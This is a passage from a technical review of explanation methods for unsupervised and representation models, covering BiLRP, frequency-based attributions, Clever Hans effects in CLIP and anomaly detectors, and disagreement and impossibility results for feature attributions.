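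The examples largely take the place of labels, since a user who collects 100 pictures of cats has in effect labelled them. But Lin and colleagues found that even one corpus picture can work well, and that results changed little above 20. The foil can be a random sample. The user can also choose the examples after training, and so can use COCOA to ask about a class that the model's makers never thought of.

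With CLIP, a model that gives pictures and captions comparable representations, the user can write a caption instead of collecting pictures. In a street scene, COCOA highlighted the bicycle when the caption was "a photo of a bicycle" and the car when the caption was "car". Label-free importance spread its highlights over much of the picture in most of the examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA can't explain resemblance to a corpus about which the model has learned nothing. It will still return a heat map in that case, so the user has to check separately that the encoder can distinguish the corpus from the foil.

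### How far the gap has closed

There are now surveys devoted to explaining clusters. *Interpretable Clustering* (2024) sorts the methods by whether they act before, during or after the clustering. But *Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information* (2025) says that unsupervised tasks have received less attention than supervised ones, and *Explainable clustering*, a review by Dewoprabowo, Stefanus and Saptawijaya accepted in July 2025, describes a growing need for such work.

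Much of the new research also explains something other than a single assignment. The 2025 paper on normal forms describes each cluster as a whole with a short set of tags. In *Explainable Evidential Clustering*, Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues (2025) explain models that can leave an instance undecided between clusters, a problem they call underexplored. They approximate the clustering with a decision tree that keeps its mistakes tolerable, which is closer to the surrogate trees that came before NEON than to NEON itself.

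To explain a model that outputs only a representation, researchers sometimes add a classifier trained with labels. Arrighi and colleagues wanted Grad-CAM maps for particular classes from networks trained by contrastive learning. These networks had used labels to decide which pictures should be similar, but they output no class scores, so the researchers trained a separate classifier on top of each network and explained its scores. The maps were more faithful and more stable than those from ordinary classifiers, though they differed less from one class to another. This approach is practical for anyone who has labels, but it explains the encoder and the added classifier together.

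The broadest recent count of explainability papers shows that interest has moved towards the inside of models. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 31% were about concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internals in terms that people recognise, 18% were about feature attribution, and 2% were about explanations by training data. The concept-based group includes sparse autoencoders, which are unsupervised models that break a network's representations into more readable parts. These topics don't separate models trained with labels from those trained without, so the count can't show how much of the original gap remains. It does suggest that representations are no longer neglected, although much of the work describes what they contain in general and doesn't explain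 why a particular input received its representation.

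## What explanations revealed about unsupervised models

A fault in an encoder can spread to every classifier that developers build on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in four encoders and several anomaly detectors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Since the encoders output no labels, the researchers explained the similarity between two pictures' representations. For the detectors, they explained the anomaly score. They reported many Clever Hans effects, similar to the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag.

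### BiLRP: splitting a similarity among pairs of features

Label-free importance gives each feature of one input a number. BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, gives a number to each pair of features, one from each input. It explains the inner product of the two representations, Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′), by running relevance propagation from every entry k back to both inputs and multiplying the results:

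Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢ(Φₖ, x) · Rⱼ(Φₖ, x′)

Here Rᵢ(Φₖ, x) is the relevance of feature i of input x to entry k. In ReLU networks without bias terms, the numbers for all the pairs sum to the similarity.

The lender's encoder from the previous section turns a file into (x1 + x2, x3). Our applicant, with all three marks, has the representation (2, 1). A second applicant, with a missed payment and a new account but no high debt, has (1, 1). Their similarity is 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3, which BiLRP divides as follows.

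| Our applicant | Second applicant's missed payment | Second applicant's new account |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| High debt | 1 | 0 |
| New account | 0 | 1 |

The second row pairs our applicant's high debt with the other applicant's missed payment. The encoder stores only the sum of these two facts, so it can't distinguish them. An ordinary attribution would give only the row totals, 1 for each fact, so it would not show that the encoder treats them alike.

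BiLRP needs 1,024 backward passes for a representation with 512 entries, so Eberle and colleagues first compressed theirs to 100 entries using random combinations. They tested BiLRP on a network that counts matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct pairs are known, and it identified the pairs more accurately than three simpler methods. They also found an early Clever Hans effect in a network that gave high similarity to neighbouring frames of a football video. Much of the similarity came from the motionless corner flag, although the network had seemed able to follow a moving player. Researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

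### Chest X-rays with matching text

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated conditions early in the pandemic, when scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 negative chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, of which 342 were positive. They encoded each X-ray with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and captions, and trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 from the representations.

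The classifier reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative X-rays. It labelled every NIH test image correctly but wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%) as positive. The true rate is uncertain because the sample is so small, but even 20% would be far too high for a diagnostic tool.

BiLRP traced the similarity between positive X-rays to text printed on both images rather than to the lungs. Ordinary LRP heat maps showed that the classifier also used such markings, and that it treated markings in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub images had different markings from the NIH ones, which explains why the classifier often misclassified them as positive. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, reports in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used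 machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

The way the researchers combined the data also encouraged the fault. All 272 positive training images came from GitHub, while 94% of the negative ones came from the NIH. A classifier could therefore do well in training by recognising the source. This case shows that PubMedCLIP's representations make the printed text easy to use. The study has no supervised comparison for the X-rays, so it is unclear whether a network trained with labels would have avoided the fault.

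### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The general image models allow a better comparison. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the representations of CLIP and of two encoders trained on images alone, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other was to distinguish 16 kinds of fish. The baseline was a network of the same architecture trained with labels.

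BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched the trucks themselves. In pictures of people holding fish, all three encoders matched the people and hardly responded to the fish. CLIP responded mainly to faces, and the other two mainly to bodies.

The researchers then tested whether these features affected the classifiers. They added a logo to all 400 truck pictures. For the fish, they selected the pictures with people and rebalanced the classes so that seeing a person no longer helped identify the fish. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, including those for fish pictures without people.

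| Pictures | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, original | 85.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Trucks, logo added | 80.5 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Fish, original | 86.5 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| Fish, with people | 83.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.2 |
| Fish, without people | 82.5 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing because adding the logo was the only change and only CLIP's accuracy fell noticeably. "Garbage truck" made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors on the altered pictures, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Moving the copyright tag gave the same kind of direct evidence for the horses.

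The fish result is harder to interpret because part of the drop in performance has nothing to do with people. Every model did worse on both groups of fish pictures than on the original set, which can happen only because rebalancing changed how much each class counted. BarlowTwins did clearly worse on pictures with people than on those without, but SimCLR did equally badly on both. SimCLR's errors are stronger evidence that people affected its predictions. In more than 70% of their errors on pictures with people, SimCLR and BarlowTwins predicted one of the six fish that people most often hold in the original pictures, compared with 55.4% for the supervised baseline.

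The baseline also had an advantage because its training labels included the trucks and fish in the test. Its better focus on the fish may come from having learned this task rather than from supervised learning in general. Kauffmann and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a supervised network relying on the logo to recognise garbage trucks.

### Virtual layers: explaining in frequencies

For anomaly detectors, highlighting pixels may not be enough. A highlighted patch of wood doesn't show whether the detector responded to a dent or to fine speckle in the picture. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, proposed a way to separate the two. They insert a transformation T in front of the model, followed by its inverse:

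f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

The two steps cancel, so the prediction stays the same, but relevance propagation can now stop between them to give an explanation in terms of T(x). If T converts a signal into frequencies, each frequency receives a relevance score, and the total relevance is unchanged. Vielhaben and colleagues used this on a network that predicted a speaker's sex from a recording. Relevance over time was spread almost evenly and explained little, while relevance over frequency peaked at 180 to 200 Hz, which is typical of female voices. The technique also works with other attribution methods, and *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that applying it to integrated gradients is equivalent to computing integrated gradients in the frequency domain.

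In a picture, low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If an anomaly score is the squared distance to a normal picture, an instance that differs from that picture by 3 at one pixel and by 1 at the next has a score of 9 + 1 = 10. The differences (3, 1) are the sum of a smooth part, (2, 2), and an alternating part, (1, −1). Multiplying each part by the total difference at each pixel splits the score by both pixel and frequency.

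| | Low frequency | High frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 3 · 2 = 6 | 3 · 1 = 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 1 · 2 = 2 | 1 · (−1) = −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Speckle with differences of 2 and −2 would score 8, all of it from the high frequency. Averaging the two pixels would remove this speckle and reduce the score to 0.

### A factory inspector that depends on speckle

Kauffmann and colleagues applied the technique to D2Neighbors, which scores a product photograph by its squared distance to the nearest photographs of faultless products. They used MVTec-AD, a standard collection covering 15 categories of product and material, and kept the five on which D2Neighbors did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its average F1 score on these five was 0.92. F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of defects found, and a perfect score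 is 1.

The pixel explanations mostly highlighted the defects, but part of each anomaly score came from irrelevant background. The frequency explanations showed that most of the background's contribution came from high-frequency details, such as wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles.

To test the consequences, the researchers changed how the software shrinks photographs before inspection. The original method keeps some pixels and discards the rest, which leaves speckle. The new one smooths the picture with antialiasing. The pictures improved, but the F1 score of D2Neighbors fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Without the speckle, all the anomaly scores were lower, so fewer defects reached the alarm threshold.

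Lowering the threshold might recover some of this loss, since a uniform drop in the scores would leave their order unchanged. However, a factory unaware of the problem would have no reason to adjust the threshold after an apparently harmless software update.

Other detectors had the same weakness to different degrees. A version of D2Neighbors that adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones fell from 0.93 to 0.74, because absolute differences give more weight to many small differences spread over the background. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares patches using a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. About three quarters of that drop came from toothbrushes, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

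### The 2020 study of anomaly detectors

Some of the same researchers had already reported Clever Hans effects in anomaly detection. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compared three types of detector on altered handwritten digits and on MVTec-AD. A kernel density estimator measures a picture's distance from the training pictures, much like D2Neighbors. An autoencoder measures how badly it rebuilds the picture. A deep one-class model measures the picture's distance from a fixed point in a network's representation space.

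Both collections mark which pixels are anomalous, so the researchers could compute a "Clever Hans score". This is the detection accuracy minus the similarity between the heat map and the marked pixels, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The deep model had the highest score, 76.0 on toothbrushes, and the autoencoder scored 69.1 on bottles. In one picture, a large contamination lay in the centre of the bottle, but the autoencoder's anomaly score came from fine details around the edge, which were harder for it to reconstruct.

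The score exaggerates the problem, because a detector that uses only the defect's pixels can still score high. Suppose a defect fills a 10-by-10-pixel square and the heat map highlights only the 36 pixels on its border. Their cosine similarity is then 60. If the detector finds every defect, its Clever Hans score is 40, although it never used an irrelevant pixel. The bottle is better evidence, since the highlighted details were far from the contamination.

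The remedy in 2020 was to put the three detectors' scores on a common scale and average them, so that each could catch anomalies the others missed. The combination detected fewer defects than the deep model alone but had a lower Clever Hans score.

### Repairs to the encoder and the detectors

The later study instead removed the features that the explanations had identified. In CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. For the anomaly detectors, they blurred every picture before training and before use.

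| Model and repair | Original data, before → after repair | Changed data, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on trucks, five feature maps deleted (accuracy) | 85.0% → 85.2% | 80.5% → 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, blur (F1) | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore, blur (F1) | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.96 |

The changed data are the trucks with logos and the photographs shrunk with antialiasing. The repairs removed almost all of the loss and didn't lower performance on the original data. Deleting too many maps did lower performance, though. With 20 deleted, CLIP's accuracy fell to 81.2% on both sets of trucks.

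These tests are favourable to the repairs because antialiasing is a mild blur, so blurring every picture makes the old and new photographs nearly alike. The result doesn't show that the detectors would withstand a change of lighting or camera. The study gives no results after repair for the fish or the X-rays. Deleting text features would also be a mistake if a later task involved reading signs.

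Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder once instead of repairing every classifier built on it. This saves work when the unwanted feature is irrelevant to all the tasks, as speckle usually is. If the feature is useful in some tasks, it is better to remove it only from the classifiers that misuse it.

### Training method or training data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the models and training methods, which favour some features over others. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces help it do so. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise when two random crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops.

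Their claim is strongest for detectors that measure distance by comparing pictures pixel by pixel. Such a detector cannot learn that wood grain is harmless, however many pictures of wood it stores. The 2020 study supports this with an approximation for pictures with very many pixels, where the distances to all the training pictures become nearly equal. The kernel density estimator then measures little more than the distance to the average training picture, so ordinary variation in the grain can outweigh a small hole.

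The evidence is weaker for the encoders. SimCLR and BarlowTwins differ from CLIP in their data as well as their method, because CLIP learned from its own collection of 400 million captioned pictures, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. As that title suggests, captions are also a form of supervision, so it is debatable whether CLIP and PubMedCLIP, which the X-ray and truck cases depend on, are unsupervised.

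Changing only the training data has a large effect. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues found that more than half of the nearly two billion pictures in a popular training collection contained text, and that captions often repeated it. They trained several CLIP models in the same way on equally large samples. Models trained only on pictures with text were best at spotting words, but one trained on 12 million of these pictures recognised ordinary objects with 12.9% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for a model trained on the same number of pictures without text.

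Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied the method and the data separately in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained a CLIP model and an image-only model of the same size on the same two billion pictures, then tested both on questions about text and charts.

| Training method | Pictures used | Score on text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | All | 36.1 |
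| Image-only | All | 26.8 |
| Image-only | The half that contain text | 33.2 |
| Image-only | The 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents | 40.4 |

With the same pictures, captions gave CLIP a 9.3-point advantage, which supports the claim about training methods. But choosing different pictures raised the image-only model's score by 13.6 points. An encoder can't rely on text that it doesn't represent, though it may be able to read text without wrongly relying on it. Both the method and the data therefore matter, and the cases in the 2025 study can't show which matters more.

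### How common the problem is

Kauffmann and colleagues call Clever Hans effects widespread in unsupervised learning. Their cases show that the effects occur in well-known models of different kinds, but not how often they occur. The four encoders share one type of architecture, the two general tasks cover 24 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers chose the five factory categories because D2Neighbors did well on them. Measuring frequency would require testing many models on tasks chosen without knowing the results.

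Pathology research comes closer to this for one kind of irrelevant feature. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so their images carry a recognisable signature. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders for tissue images and found that all of them strongly represented which hospital an image came from. Classifiers built on these encoders often confused one type of cancer with another when the images came from the same hospital.

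In a larger study from July 2025, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 encoders on images from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every one. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the hospital could be identified from the representations with 88% to 98% accuracy, and one classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the tissue came from a hospital associated with healthy samples.

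In these studies, the researchers didn't need BiLRP to find the hospital signature, because they already suspected it and knew where each image came from. Explanations are more useful when nobody has thought of the irrelevant feature or recorded it, as with the logo on the trucks. Being able to predict the hospital from a representation doesn't show that a particular diagnosis depends on the hospital signature, so the classifiers' errors are more important evidence.

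The pathology results also suggest that more data can help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that robustness in the study of 20 encoders correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). The encoders also differed in other ways, so the amount of data may not be the cause. BIFOLD adds that models trained with text reports were among the most robust, so learning from text doesn't always make an encoder worse at ignoring irrelevant features.

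Correcting the representations afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead trains existing encoders further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. It measures success with the robustness index of Kömen and colleagues, which measures whether images with similar representations share the same biology more often than the same hospital. Across ten encoders, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on other pathology tasks also improved.

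## What the methods share and where they disagree

Whether a model outputs a class score, an anomaly score or a similarity, one can explain the output by taking features away and measuring how it changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 methods do this, including LIME and SHAP, and that three choices fully specify each of them:

1. What counts as absent. A method can set a missing feature to 0, cover it with grey, blur it, or average over the values it might have had.
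2. Which output to explain. This is usually the score, but it can also be the decision or the model's error.
3. How to summarise the changes. A method can remove one feature at a time, add one at a time, or average over many groups, as SHAP does.

### How each choice changes the loan explanation

Earlier tables showed how much the baseline matters for the loan applicant. The choice of output matters too. With the empty file as the baseline, SHAP gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the score. If we explain the decision instead, counting "refuse" as 1 and "grant" as 0, the values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because a new account never changes the decision. LossSHAP explains the model's error, so it also needs the correct answer. If this applicant would have repaid the loan, all three facts would get negative values, since all of them pushed the score the wrong way.

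The credit given to the missed payment depends on how a method summarizes the comparisons. The missed payment adds 0.6 when high debt is absent and nothing when it is present, so its attribution is 0.6 times the share of comparisons in which high debt is absent.

| Summary | How often high debt is absent | Missed payment gets |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one fact from the full file | Never | 0 |
| LIME, w = 0.25 | 20% | 0.12 |
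| LIME, w = 1 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 50%, averaged over all orders | 0.3 |
| Add one fact to the empty file | Always | 0.6 |

Covert and two colleagues show that LIME's regression, without its complexity penalty, can produce all these summaries by changing only the sample weights. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting. It matches the Shapley value here but can differ when three or more features interact. If a score rises from 0 to 1 only when three facts are all present, each fact has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Banzhaf values don't sum to the full difference, but they do add up when two features are merged. If the data set merges two of the three facts into one column, that column's Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of the two old values. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the two old Shapley values summed to 2/3. Covert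 and colleagues, two of whom also invented SHAP, consider the Shapley value the most complete summary but concede that which property is better depends on the use.

They also prove that conditional averaging is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the laws of probability for the real data. This is a weaker reason to use conditional averaging when studying the model, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores, such as the new phone number in the loan example. Some methods remove a feature only partly. Blurring a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, and LIME for tables replaces a number with one from a different bin, so the replacement still depends on the original.

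Gradients and relevance propagation remove nothing, so they fall outside this framework. Deng and colleagues cover them by sorting attribution methods into seven families, each with its own formula. For LRP and DeepLIFT, the formula multiplies the output by one matrix per layer, and the two methods differ only in how they fill the matrices.

### Eleven answers for one applicant

The table collects the results for the applicant with all three marks, whose score is 0.9.

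| Method | Missed payment | High debt | New account | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | How far would the score fall if only this fact changed? |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | How steep is the score at this file? |
| LIME, w = 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.2 | Which linear formula best fits files close to this one? |
| LIME, w = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Which linear formula best fits all eight files? |
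| SHAP, empty file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Why 0.9 and not 0.1? |
| SHAP, average of all files | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.1 | Why 0.9 and not 0.65? |
| Integrated gradients, empty file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Why 0.9 and not 0.1? |
| Integrated gradients, half of everything | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Why 0.9 and not 0.8? |
| Basic LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Which active parts of the network produced the score? |
| Anchors | enough alone | enough alone | not in the rule | What is enough for a refusal? |
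| Counterfactual | clear it | clear it | keep it | What is the smallest change that gets the loan? |

Anchors would report only one of its two rules. Influence functions are left out because they identify which past files shaped the model, and this formula had no training data.

The new account ranks first in six of the nine numerical rows, and none of these rows contains a calculation error. Most of the differences arise because the methods address different questions. Removal gives the missed payment a score of 0, while Anchors identifies it as sufficient for refusal. Both results are correct because either the missed payment or the high debt would be enough for a refusal on its own.

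Other differences come from the baseline, such as those between the two SHAP rows and between the two integrated gradients rows. A third source of disagreement is approximation error, which occurs when integrated gradients takes too few steps or when LIME or Kernel SHAP samples too few perturbations. It doesn't appear in the table because eight files are few enough for exact results.

More computation removes only the differences caused by approximation. When two explanations conflict, it makes sense to increase the number of samples first and then give both methods the same baseline. If they still conflict, the methods are usually measuring different things. LRP is an exception, because it can produce different relevances for two networks that compute the same score.

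Asking which of two attributions is correct makes sense if the user has a particular question. For example, an applicant may ask whether clearing the missed payment alone would help, and it would not. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which attribution is correct usually makes little sense, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, but this is true only if the user has no such question.

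### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

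The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a refusal gives debt +0.5, income −0.3 and age +0.2, and another gives debt +0.4, age −0.3 and income −0.1. Ranking the features by size, ignoring the signs, gives these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both explanations include | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
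| Sign agreement | Top features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad. They used two tabular datasets (COMPAS, with 7 features per defendant, and German Credit, with 20 per loan applicant), a collection of news sentences, and photographs.

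For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods' orders were closer to opposite than to identical. This pattern fits the differences in what the methods measure. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both report slopes, agreed strongly with each other. So did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both multiply a slope by a distance from the baseline. But the two groups disagreed strongly. Approximation error can explain little of this, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed, and they computed the SHAP values for COMPAS exactly.

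Disagreement was worse for text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole segments of the picture or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features. Part of this is arithmetic, because two random orders match in one position on average, however many features there are. Random orders therefore have an average rank agreement of 0.14 for 7 features and 0.05 for 20. Lower rank agreement on a dataset with more features doesn't show that the methods explain predictions less well.

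### What practitioners do about it

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of cases, the participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The examples favoured agreement because, according to the paper's appendix, Krishna and colleagues had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations correlated best.

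Participants who saw a disagreement could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends". They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, such as a preference for newer papers. In another third, they said that one explanation matched intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

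Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with well-documented software. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The sample is small, but the reasons are worrying because choosing the explanation that matches intuition favours plausibility and could lead someone to discard the only explanation that shows a fault in the model.

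### Newer measurements

Recent studies have tried to separate the causes of disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) compares how SHAP and LIME respond when a numeric feature, age, is divided into bins. The change in age's attribution had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in the predicted probability for SHAP, but only about 0.10 for LIME. This may be because the methods answer different questions, since SHAP values must account for the score, while LIME's surrogate can absorb a shift in its constant term. LIME's approximation could also be hiding a real effect, since its results for the same instance varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The paper doesn't settle which reason is correct.

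SHAP can also give different explanations for the same case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied both the sample of cases that SHAP averages over and the trained model, using four tables of 392 to 45,960 rows. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than changing the sample did on the smaller tables, while changing the sample had the larger effect on the larger tables. A user with plenty of data can therefore make SHAP more consistent by averaging over a larger sample. With little data, even an exact explanation may change after retraining, because the model has changed.

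*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the explanation method fixed and compares different types of model that make equivalent predictions. Across 24 data sets and 93,510 comparisons, models of different types got different attributions, even when they had the same training data. Two explanations that disagree in this way can both be correct. Suppose a second lender uses the applicant's new phone number instead of the new account, and the two facts always occur together. Both lenders give every real applicant the same score, but correct explanations of their formulas will name different facts. An attribution therefore describes one model, and doesn't show that every accurate model needs the same features.

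### The impossibility theorems

Even if all methods agreed, users might not be able to answer their question from the numbers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know how the score responds to a small change in one of the instance's features, such as whether a little less debt would lower the refusal score.

The main theorem in "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

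The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the instance and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the instance with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units can usually do this.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Suppose a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose score rises with the feature. Then its guaranteed success rate for models whose score falls is at most 20%. Guessing "rises" 80% of the time without looking at the attribution would do just as well.

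The proof can use models that depend on only one feature. For example, suppose two lenders look only at debt, and both give a refusal score of 0.1 for no debt and 0.7 for £10,000. Lender A's score rises steadily in between. Lender B's score rises to 0.8 at £9,000 and then falls by 0.1 for every further £1,000. With zero debt as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute 0.6 to debt for either lender. But if an applicant with £10,000 of debt repays £500, the score falls to 0.67 with lender A and rises to 0.75 with lender B.

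The attribution doesn't show this difference because it also depends on the score far from the instance. Changing the score at the baseline can give the attribution any chosen value, even if the behaviour around £10,000 stays the same. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the score, and an attribution of 0 doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

Lender B is unusual, and a theorem about guarantees doesn't show how often real models behave like this. For a simple family of one-feature formulas with a randomly drawn coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also tested trained networks on five tabular data sets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and shellfish) and three sets of small images.

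For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. To establish the right answers, they moved each feature to 20 values within 10% of its range above or below its original value. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction of change would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the questions were about small changes. On images, no method did much better than chance. The image result matters less because people rarely ask what a single pixel does. The tabular results are more troubling because many applicants want to know what changing one entry in their file would do.

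### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. In the example of the two lenders, a single query with £9,500 of debt shows whether repaying £500 helps. Testing combinations of features takes many more queries. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a model's response to ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the score can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

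The theorems don't undermine the original purpose of SHAP and integrated gradients. With either lender, an attribution of 0.6 correctly accounts for the difference between 0.1 and 0.7. The theorems don't apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the effect of a change, or to yes-or-no features like the three in the main loan example. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The main theorem doesn't cover Anchors or counterfactuals, which are not complete and linear attributions.

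*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to those methods. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. All four become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For example, SHAP values and anchors are informative if the model is known to be a shallow tree, and gradients are informative if the score is known to be neither steep nor sharply curved.

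Günther and colleagues therefore suggest including information about the model's stability with the explanation. If a lender guaranteed that the slope of its score barely changes between £0 and £10,000 of debt, applicants could rule out lender B. An attribution of 0.6 would then be good evidence that repaying £500 lowers the refusal score.

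## Tests of whether explanations are faithful and useful

Anyone can check an explanation of the lender's model against the model's formula. A neural network's calculation is just as fixed, but it is too long to read and doesn't come with a list of reasons. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore calls the correct explanation of a model trained on real data "fundamentally ill-defined".

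Researchers often score heat maps against the parts of a photograph people have marked as important, but this mostly measures plausibility. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a map can score well just by highlighting the centre of every picture. They also note that a user who sees a strange map can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

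A survey whose database search ended in January 2025 found more than 400 measures of explanation quality in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure faithfulness directly, and three more measure it partly.

| Type of test | Publications that propose a version |
|---|---|
| Compare with an answer that people marked or that the data set was built to have | 119 |
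| Change features in order of importance | 75 |
| Explain a model simple enough to read | 12 |
| Retrain the model after changing the data | 10 |
| Scramble the model's weights | 5 |

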